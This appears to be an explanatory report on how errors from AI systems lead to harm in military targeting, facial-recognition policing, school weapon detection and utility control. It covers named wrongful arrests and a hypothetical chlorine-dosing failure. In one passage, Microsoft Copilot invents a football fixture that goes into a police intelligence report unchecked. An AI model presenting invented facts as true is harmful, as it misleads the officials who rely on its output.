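Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) is a joint investigation with The Independent into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed him in February 2024, on a night when US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in those attacks and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

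When the journalists asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that the technology officer had described. If the military had no records of whether AI was used, that would explain both answers, but the first would then not be evidence that AI played no part.

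The omission affects more than one family. The military investigates reports of civilian deaths, and Airwars has read hundreds of the resulting assessments. The assessments cover whether a strike harmed civilians, but not the technology that helped select the target. Even if every assessment were accurate, nobody could use them to tell whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous. Palantir's claim that Maven helps protect civilians and its critics' claim that Maven puts them at risk are therefore equally hard to test.

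Recording only whether AI was used in each strike would help but would not be enough. Maven found the target at Barisha, whereas at Minab people had listed the site long before and the software helped prepare the attack. A useful record would include what the AI contributed at each step and how old the intelligence was. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer vision models, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and strike records could carry the same notice.

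Each year without such records makes the comparison harder. If nearly every strike passes through Maven, there will be few comparable strikes without it. Researchers would then have to compare versions of the software, or missions on which commanders used it differently.

### US rules on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot.

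The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before its formal development and again before its use in the field. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of that review if the military need is urgent. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt from the review, and this exemption probably covers Patriot's automatic mode.

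Maven falls outside the definition because it does not fire anything and a person formally chooses the target. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer has approved also falls outside it. The Minab strike could therefore have fully complied with the directive, which guards against machines attacking without a human decision. At Minab, people made the decision using false information.

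The rules on targeting matter more for such a case. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects and to take feasible precautions to verify a target, whether or not they use AI. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The unpublished document, which Manson has seen, calls for everyone involved to share standardised intelligence on targets and not to rely on local databases, according to InoSMI's translation. If the military followed that rule, a note like the analyst's would reach the people who needed it. But the doctrine cannot connect the databases by itself, and it states that no single solution has emerged for integrating the many systems.

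Some suppliers have tried to limit how their AI is used. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" when it renegotiated its contract with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. Neither restriction would have applied to Minab, where people approved the attack.

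International negotiators use a similar boundary. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, notes that a treaty using this definition would therefore not apply to target identification systems such as Maven.

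## Policing: from an alert to an arrest or an armed response

Police mistakes are easier to trace than military ones, partly because people who are wrongly arrested can sue. Court papers and official inquiries show how a wrong output led police to jail someone or draw a gun, and which later check should have prevented it.

### From a face match to a warrant

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. In a *retrospective search*, an investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and software looks for similar faces in a database that may hold millions of people. Even if the suspect is not in the database, the software can still return the closest lookalikes. If a database held ten million innocent people and the software wrongly matched a photo to one face in a million, a search would return about ten of them.

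In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out the sequence alleged in her lawsuit:

1. Surveillance cameras filmed a woman who used a fake identity card in incidents involving several Fargo-area banks.
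2. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photo from the card through facial recognition software. It returned one of Lipps's social media pictures as a possible lead.
3. A Fargo detective, who is not accused of using the software himself, requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest.

According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo's search included the surveillance photos. He pointed out that the person using a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. If the card did carry a photo of Lipps, the software matched it correctly, and a more accurate algorithm would not have protected her.

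The detective could have compared Lipps with the woman on the surveillance footage. In her lawsuit, Lipps says the two differed in build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo had the same lead but told MPR News it never had enough evidence to charge anyone in its own case. A judge can also refuse a warrant, but the judge relies on what the detective submits.

Lipps's bank records, which she and her lawyer had to provide, finally exposed the mistake by showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She left jail on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. By then she had lost her home and car. The match may not explain all her time in jail, because she spent part of it in a Tennessee jail while the authorities resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

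Lipps is seeking $10 million. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on her claims about the detective, but Zibolski publicly admitted the mix-up over the photos.

### Checks that repeat the error

In other cases, police did seek confirmation, but from a source that the match had already influenced. Yu and Wessler write in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that at least seven people were wrongfully arrested after police put the software's suggestion in a photo line-up. The software picks someone who resembles the culprit, while the other people in the line-up usually look less like the culprit. A witness who chooses the lookalike appears to confirm the match independently, but the witness and the software relied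 on the same resemblance. This is a common-cause failure, as when an engineer checks software against the same outdated map it used.

Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, including Robert Dillon. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes how police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Dillon using a match from grainy footage and a restaurant employee's line-up identification. According to the lawsuit, police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", although Dillon lived five hours away, or that a search of number plate cameras had found no sign of his car near the restaurant.

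A facial recognition match can also lose its caveats as it passes from one organisation to another. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Detectives in those two counties could not tell from that word that an unknown person had identified her using unknown software. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

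Even an accurately reported score can mislead. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that software in Jacksonville flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car. Such a figure normally measures how similar two images are on the software's own scale. It does not mean there is an 85% chance that they show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many other people in the database look alike. Richardson lived 400 miles away and time cards showed him at work during the sale, but he spent 86 days in custody.

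### How many wrongful arrests

The ACLU gave the highest published total of wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States in June 2026, counting 15 people. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, counted seven as of April 2024. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* put the total at ten by August 2025, all but one of them Black. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported on another Jacksonville arrest in September but gave the man a pseudonym, so he may already be among the 15.

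These totals count only publicised cases, so they are minimums. They also can't show how fast wrongful arrests are increasing, because years can pass before a case becomes public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until April 2026. No one can calculate an error rate from the totals either, because there is no national count of searches.

Number plate readers make similar mistakes at a simpler task. In February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a plate, and officers detained an innocent couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back of the car. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) includes the case in its collection of such errors. An officer could have caught this mistake by reading the plate before acting, but a quick look can't establish the identity of someone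 who resembles a suspect.

### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly false alerts

The share of live facial recognition alerts that are correct depends on both the software and the proportion of people in the crowd who are wanted, known as the *base rate*.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of them, or 18, and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 other people, or about 100. Only 18 of the roughly 118 alerts, about 15%, are correct, even though the software correctly ignores 99.9% of people who are not on the watchlist.

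In general:

*share of alerts that are right = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)*

The table keeps the crowd at 100,000 and the detection rate at 90%.

| Wanted people in the crowd | False alerts per person not on the list | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| **20** | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | About 10 | 64% |
| **2** | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | About 10 | 15% |
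| **20** | 1 in 300,000 | 18 | About 0.3 | 98% |

The third row uses the same software as the second, but in a place with fewer wanted people. If a force moved its cameras from a busy city centre to a quiet village, most of its alerts could therefore become false. A longer watchlist also raises the chance of a false match, because the software compares each passer-by with every entry.

### What British police data show

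The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate, about ten in more than three million faces, is close to the one in the last row of the table. Its cameras raised roughly 2,000 alerts in the year to September 2025, so more than 99% were right. One reason is that the base rate seems to have been higher than in the invented crowd, with about one true alert for every 1,500 faces compared with one for every 5,500 or so.

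Police elsewhere report similar results. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) reports that a trial in Western Australia produced nine wrong alerts from 1.38 million faces, or about one in 150,000. CaraComp sells facial recognition software, so an official evaluation would be better evidence.

Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force believes chance could explain this, but that depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and everyone was equally likely to cause a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times. If a quarter were Black, the figure would be about once in 2,400, which would be strong evidence of an imbalance. The software might not be the only cause, since Black passers-by have more faces to resemble when a watchlist includes many Black people. To settle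 the question, the force would need to publish the ethnic make-up of the crowds and of its watchlists.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police under controlled conditions. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) used volunteers whose identities the testers knew, so it could also measure missed matches. At one common setting, the system detected 89% of volunteers on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one person in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, compared with one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

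At the false alert rate for the longer list, only about half of the alerts in the invented crowd would be correct. The Metropolitan Police's much better results in the street probably come largely from a stricter setting, which requires two faces to be more alike before the software raises an alert. The stricter setting also makes the software miss more wanted people.

NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the common setting, but Black people were significantly more likely to trigger them at looser settings. Anyone claiming that a product is fair therefore needs to state which setting the police use.

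NPL found much larger differences in a retrospective search tool for the Police National Database, which holds custody photos from across the UK. At one setting, the tool wrongly suggested someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to results the Home Office published in December 2025. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

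The Guardian reported that police leaders had tightened the setting after learning of the imbalance, but reversed the change when the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. These percentages don't separate the lost leads that would have been useful from those that would have pointed to innocent people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm.

### What the arrests are worth

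The Metropolitan Police says live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in a year and contributed to a fall in London's murder rate.

The arrest figure is credible as a count, and some of those arrested may have been dangerous people whom officers would otherwise have walked past. But it doesn't show how many arrests led to a charge or conviction, or how many of those people police would have found anyway. The murder claim is much harder to support, because a citywide murder rate can fall for many other reasons.

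A fairer test would compare similar places or days. A force could pair similar locations and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets cameras, while giving both the same number of officers. It could then compare arrests per officer hour, court outcomes, and crime in the surrounding streets, in case offenders had moved there. Volunteers on a test watchlist could walk past the cameras to show how many people the system misses in ordinary use.

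Retrospective searches need a different test, because the main danger is that police pursue a wrong lead too far. Forces could record every search, what investigators did with each suggestion, and whether later evidence supported the suggestion or ruled it out. Without such records, the public learns about successful prosecutions but not about most abandoned leads.

### Rules for acting on a match

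In England and Wales, an alert alone does not give an officer the power to arrest someone. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police there, requires an officer to assess the alert and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer making an arrest without a warrant also needs reasonable grounds for suspicion and a reason why the arrest is necessary.

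Under the guidance, forces should also build a new watchlist shortly before each deployment, which reduces but cannot eliminate the risk of acting on a cancelled warrant. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework, because the existing rules came from general police powers, data protection and human rights law, and guidance.

A practical advantage of live recognition is that the officer is in the same street as the person and can look at them, ask questions and check documents before making an arrest. In the Lipps case, the detective was in a different state and asked for a warrant without first meeting the suspect.

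The US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest but does not specify how much weight a face match deserves. Many police departments tell officers that a match is only a lead. Wessler argues that these warnings are not enough, because the extra steps officers take, such as a line-up, can make the result less reliable.

Some places have set firmer limits. Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using facial recognition. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law. That rule would have blocked the warrant for Robert Dillon, which relied only on those two pieces of evidence.

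Fargo's response was narrower. In March 2026, Zibolski temporarily banned detectives from using facial recognition results from other police departments and promised them training. The ban would have kept the West Fargo result out of the case, but a detective could make the same mistake if Fargo itself submitted a photo from a fake card for a search. Requiring detectives to establish where a suspect was at the time of the crime would protect people in Lipps's position whether the lead came from software or an anonymous caller.

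### A weapon alert that three people had cancelled

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, human review caught the AI's mistake, but armed police came anyway.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained staff in a central safety office are supposed to review each alert and either cancel it or confirm it and call the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

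On 20 October 2025, the alert followed a different route:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **7.04 pm** | Omnilert raised an alert about a student outside the school |
| **7.05 to 7.06 pm** | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer reviewed the image and cancelled the alert |
| **7.17 pm** | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station |
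| **7.23 pm** | The first police arrived |

The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty Doritos bag.

A report from Maryland's education inspector general, also covered by The Banner, explains why the cancellation did not stop the response. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which could make the second message with the cancellation easy to miss. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police who had already cleared the school grounds.

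Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and one of the three people who cancelled it also worked there. Even so, the officers who went to the school were responding to what the district calls "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon." That description omitted both the software and the reviewers' rejection of the alert, much as the word "recognized" left out the source of Kimberlee Williams's name.

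The inspector general found that Omnilert had raised thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required police. This is unsurprising, since cameras record vastly more phones, bags and hands than guns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students' lawsuit describes the finding as more than 99% false positives. That is a stronger claim, because an alert about a police officer's own pistol, for example, would be correct but would not need an armed response.

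When a system sends many false alerts, even rare lapses in communication can lead to armed responses. Suppose it sends 3,000 false alerts to 15 people each, and central staff cancel every one. If a recipient misses the cancellation and calls the police once in every 10,000 messages, there will be four or five armed responses. Sending each alert to fewer people would reduce that number even if the AI didn't improve. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive the alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and more regular training.

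A stricter arrangement would show the alert only to the central reviewers until they had confirmed it. This would delay the response to a real gun if the reviewers were slow, although on this occasion they took no more than two minutes. Alternatively, the police could check the alert's status before sending officers. Here they would have seen that it had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal's report.

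It's still unclear why the software raised the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had worked as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). That is true if the system's purpose is only to send images for review, but the students and their families also had to deal with everything that followed the review.

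Four current and former students sued in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. The complaint alleges that an officer told the students as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." It also alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the error. If so, human reviewers first missed the mistake and then caught it within two minutes.

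The county says Omnilert has also helped prevent harm. A councilman said officials had shown him examples, but the public statement does not describe any. Assessing the benefit would require the county to publish how many real weapons the system found, how many of these weapons staff would otherwise have missed, and how many weapons the system failed to detect.

### A football match that never took place

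In October 2025, the safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group, which brings together the council, emergency services and other bodies, relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

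Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, invented the fixture. The fixture appeared in the report as an ordinary statement about the past, and the group had no obvious reason to ask where it came from. Unlike a face match, it came with no score or picture for a reviewer to examine.

The person who used Copilot, or colleagues who read the report, could have caught the error by looking up the fixture, which would have taken a minute or two. The advisory group was another check, but its other members depended on the police for intelligence about visiting supporters.

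People noticed the error before they knew that an AI assistant had produced it. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter that named Copilot as the source. A force that recorded when staff used AI assistants could have given MPs the right answer the first time.

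The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, reviewed the force's advice and found that the force had shown confirmation bias, favouring evidence for the decision it already preferred. He found other inaccuracies, including exaggerated claims about Maccabi supporters at a 2024 match in Amsterdam. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired days later.

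The AI error was therefore only one flaw in the case for excluding the supporters, and probably not the decisive one. Deleting the West Ham match would have left the exaggerated account of Amsterdam in place. Confirmation bias also helps explain why nobody made a simple check, since people tend to check claims less carefully when they support what they already think.

A ban on Copilot would have prevented the invented match but left the other inaccuracies in place. Requiring an original source for each factual claim would have caught more of the errors. The invented match would have failed that requirement because there was no match report to cite, and checking the claims about Amsterdam with the Dutch police could have exposed the exaggerations.

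## Infrastructure: from a model's output to a valve, a breaker or an operator

In policing and defence, a person usually has to act on a model's output before it can cause harm. At a utility, equipment can act on the output automatically, so the danger depends heavily on where in the plant the model runs.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the *Purdue model*, which sorts its equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the head office. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners use these levels to show where utilities use AI or could use it.

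| Level | What it contains | How AI is used |
|---|---|---|
| **0: Field devices** | Sensors, pumps and valves | Readings from the devices train models |
| **1: Local controllers** | Small industrial computers that run one process | Small predictive models detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep the process in a safe state |
| **2: Local supervision** | Control room software and screens for one process | Predictive models look for early signs of a fault and alert operators |
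| **3: Site-wide supervision** | Systems that manage a whole site and store its measurements | Predictive models forecast maintenance needs, and other AI recommends actions to operators |
| **4 and 5: Business networks** | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents help with workflows, and other AI looks for threats in IT and OT data |

An error at a higher level has to pass through more steps before it affects equipment. If a language model at Level 4 misreads a manual, people still have to pass on its advice and change a setting. A model in a Level 1 controller can move a valve before anyone has seen its output. But that model usually runs only one process, whereas a bad recommendation at Level 3 can affect a whole site.

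A faulty gauge at Level 0 can cause errors at higher levels, because the controller, the control room and the maintenance planners all use its readings.

CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A controller beside a pump may then depend directly on a supplier's server, with none of the usual layers in between. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the product can run without a constant connection and to make sure they can switch off its AI features. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice.

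When a model runs outside the plant, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the model has no persistent access to the plant. This works for a model that only gives advice, but not for one that controls a pump, because its commands would have to travel back into the plant.

### The risks in one maintenance project

The agencies' list of risks starts with attackers who manipulate an AI system, but most of it concerns failures without an attacker. Their worked example can illustrate these risks. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict each failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

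Generators rarely fail, so the company may have too few examples of failure to train a useful model. It would also have to gather sensor readings in one place, and the agencies warn that an intruder who stole them could use them to plan a more precise attack.

A model that works at first may become less accurate if the company starts running its generators harder. The agencies recommend setting a threshold in advance at which the plant goes back to a system without AI. That forces the company to decide, before it comes to rely on the model, how much error it will accept.

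When real faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as with face matches in a quiet village. Suppose the company has 100 generators and, in a typical month, one is about to fail. If the model detects 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators, it will raise about five false alarms for every real one. The agencies therefore want operators to know how many false alarms a system raises compared with the number of real faults.

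Alarms take longer to resolve when the model doesn't show why it raised them. An engineer who can't tell whether the model reacted to vibration or to a broken thermometer has to check both. Software that explains a model's outputs might help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT.

Staff who depend on the model may stop inspecting the generators themselves. The agencies suggest training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, including separate vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An engineer might hear a failing bearing, for example, and the model may not have that information.

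Finally, the project makes the plant more complex. Older equipment may store data in formats the model can't use, and the link between the equipment and the model adds another point of failure. If the company later lets the model schedule shutdowns automatically, its actions become more tightly coupled, which the agencies associate with a higher risk of cascading failure.

The only risk mentioned in the example is that the company might waste money by replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be far worse, especially if the generator supplies a hospital. The company does require reliable detection of failures, but none of its three measures of success counts failures the model misses.

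### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Their main reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. They also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own.

Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025 and may now make errors less often. But an engineer who hands a safety decision to one needs to know its error rate under the plant's own conditions. General tests do not measure that rate, and a supplier's update can replace the model the engineer tested.

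The advice covers AI that makes decisions and leaves more room for AI that informs them. That boundary is less firm than it looks, because the agencies worry that false information will reach the people who decide, and a tired operator who always follows an assistant's recommendations has in effect let it decide.

This caution is also in some tension with the agencies' account of Level 1, which lists small models that help keep a process in a known safe state. The two positions are compatible if the small model has one narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly and a simpler protection backs it up, but they would be hard to reconcile if the model were the only protection.

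### One wrong dose, two kinds of authority

A hypothetical water treatment plant shows what changes when a model moves from advice to control. All the quantities and times below are assumptions.

The plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour. It adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Impurities use up 1 milligram, and the other milligram stays in the water to protect it on its way to people's homes. Before it reaches them, the treated water passes through a tank that holds four hours' supply. The plant must not send out water with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

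A model calculates the chlorine dose from river conditions and a chlorine sensor near the dosing pump. At 10 am, dirt on the sensor makes it read almost zero. The model treats this as a sign of heavy pollution and chooses a dose of 10 milligrams per litre. But the river is normal, so at that dose the water would enter the tank with 9 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

If the tank mixes evenly, the concentration in it after *t* hours at the wrong dose is:

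*c* = 9 − 8 × *e*^(−*t*/4)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The concentration starts at 1 and climbs towards 9. After 69 minutes it reaches 3, and a separate sensor at the outlet raises an alarm. After 113 minutes it reaches the limit of 4. Staff who learn of the problem from the alarm therefore have 44 minutes to stop the water leaving the plant.

The table assumes that an operator accepts the advice at 10.10 am in the first version, and that the model changes the dose directly at 10 am in the second.

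| Where the error could stop | If the model advises | If the model sets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Software compares the sensor with a second one** | Before the operator sees the advice | Before the dose changes |
| **An operator reviews the dose** | No fixed deadline, because the dose stays at 2 until someone accepts the advice | No review |
| **The pump's controller refuses doses above a fixed limit** | At 10.10, immediately | At 10.00, immediately |
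| **Staff test a sample from the tank's inlet by hand every hour** | At 11.00, with 63 minutes left | At 11.00, with 53 minutes left |
| **The outlet alarm sounds** | At 11.19, with 44 minutes left | At 11.09, with 44 minutes left |
| **Water above the limit leaves the plant** | 12.03 | 11.53 |

The only protection the advisory version adds is the operator's review. Once the dose has changed, the water behaves the same way in both versions. The review helps here because the operator can take ten minutes to test the water by hand while the old, correct dose continues. It helps much less if the operator only checks the same dirty sensor, whose reading seems to confirm that the water needs more chlorine.

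Waiting for the operator to run a test isn't always safe. If the river really were polluted, the water would get too little chlorine during the test, whereas a model with direct control would raise the dose at once. A ten-minute delay is tolerable in this plant because it has a four-hour tank. With a one-hour tank, the same model making the same error would leave 11 minutes between the alarm and the limit instead of 44.

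The operator's review can't catch an error of omission, as with a maintenance model that misses a faulty pump. If pollution arrives while the sensor is stuck at its normal reading, the dose stays too low in both versions. A fixed maximum dose can't help either. The plant would need a low-chlorine alarm that uses a different sensor, because without one the first sign might be illness in the town days later.

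Staffing matters as much as the model's authority. Forty-four minutes is enough for someone in the building to close a valve. If the company has stopped staffing the plant at night because the model runs it well, an engineer who lives half an hour away would arrive with 14 minutes left to find the cause and act.

Sharma and Pursiainen would probably put routine dosing under a human on the loop, which they recommend for steady operation. They add a fourth arrangement, *human in command*, for crises. People then set the goals and limits and decide when a problem goes to someone senior, and the AI works only within those rules. In the example, managers could decide during a flood how much chlorine the town should tolerate to avoid disease, a choice that nobody should leave to a dosing model.

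### AI that already controls physical plant

AI has controlled industrial equipment successfully for long periods. In early 2022, the Japanese control systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let AI operate valves in a distillation process for 35 days in a row. Ordinary automatic controls could not handle the process, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The AI used *reinforcement learning*, in which software improves by trial and error, and learned on a simulator before operating the real valves.

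That part of JSR's business became ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the system in 2023 after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that the AI cut steam consumption by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa sells the technology, but its customer's decision to keep using it is good evidence that it works.

The trial is weaker evidence about rare accidents. If an event never happens in *n* days, we can be 95% confident only that it happens, on average, less than about three times every *n* days. Even if those 35 days passed without a dangerous error, the trial alone could not rule out one every 12 days or so. A full year without one would lower the limit to about three a year, which is still too many for a process that could injure people, so the plant's other protections remain essential.

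Google's data centres have used both arrangements from the water example. From 2016, AI recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff applied them. By 2018, the AI controlled the cooling directly, partly because following its recommendations took staff too much effort. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, a local control system checked them against limits that operators had set, and staff could switch back to conventional control at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30% on average.

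These settings were favourable because both companies had good data, skilled engineers and a conventional control system to fall back on. Many small water companies lack at least the first two.

### Why documented harm is scarce

Public, verified cases of AI inside a utility causing or nearly causing physical harm appear to be very rare, if any exist. CISA and its partners cite none. Attackers have cut off electricity, and an intruder used AI at the water utility in Monterrey, but in those cases the utility's own AI did not fail.

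One explanation is that few utilities give AI much control. Nozomi Networks titled its 2026 announcement of an industry survey *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*. Two security companies sponsored the research, and a company without "robust" deployment could still let a model run one pump. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the head of a British security firm also calls adoption limited.

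AI adoption in infrastructure is moving towards control. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are putting AI applications and controllers into operation, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security monitoring, so he benefits if companies worry about these deployments.

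Lee also suggests that the lack of cases may be due to poor records, because many industrial organisations log too little about their OT to establish, after an incident, what happened or whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake.

The lack of documented harm could therefore mean that the AI is safe, that conventional protections keep it in check, or that its failures are recorded as something else. So few systems are in direct control that we wouldn't expect many accidents yet, and their absence is weak evidence of how safe such systems would be if they became common.

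### How long people could run a plant by hand

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a fallback, either conventional automation or people working by hand.

Manual operation is a weak point. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, cites a finding that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The report, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that resilience should be a central aim of American AI security policy.

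The coalition correctly quotes the figure from a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for that long without central control. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. Most of the remaining 11% or so presumably said no.

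The 40% figure may be the most worrying, since a company that doesn't know whether its fallback works can't count on it. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them.

Senior executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every leader who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's whole IT network. Thirty-eight percent thought it could continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% thought it could continue for a time on manual controls. The contrast is only suggestive, because SANS didn't publish the number of leaders and the two groups answered different questions. Losing the office network is less serious for a plant than losing central control. But Zorz reports that plant managers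 and frontline staff have to attend 58% of the leaders' emergency exercises, compared with 83% for IT security, so many of the people who would work the valves may not get to practise.

The 15% figure is probably too pessimistic for AI, because it describes the loss of the entire central control system. If only the dosing model fails, the plant can return to a fixed dose or an ordinary controller and keep its screens, alarms and remote valves. The figure becomes more relevant if a company removes the older automation once the AI has proved reliable, because manual work would then be the only fallback.

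The survey also shows how heavily plants rely on a few people and suppliers. According to Hinton, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key individuals would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk. If their main automation supplier disappeared, 58% would have to stop operating within a year, and only 10% could carry on indefinitely. Most said changing suppliers would take at least a year.

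A plant may be more likely to lose an AI supplier than an established automation company. Lee expects a market correction at some point and asks what a plant would do if an AI application vanished overnight. Companies can reduce that risk through contracts, but a promise of continued service is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt. They are better protected if they have tested a way of working without the product.

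All these answers are self-assessments, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. Vendors have reason to welcome alarming results, but respondents may just as easily overrate their readiness. Operators could test this readiness directly by switching off an AI system during a quiet week and seeing how long staff can run the process safely without it.

### The case for building resilience in now

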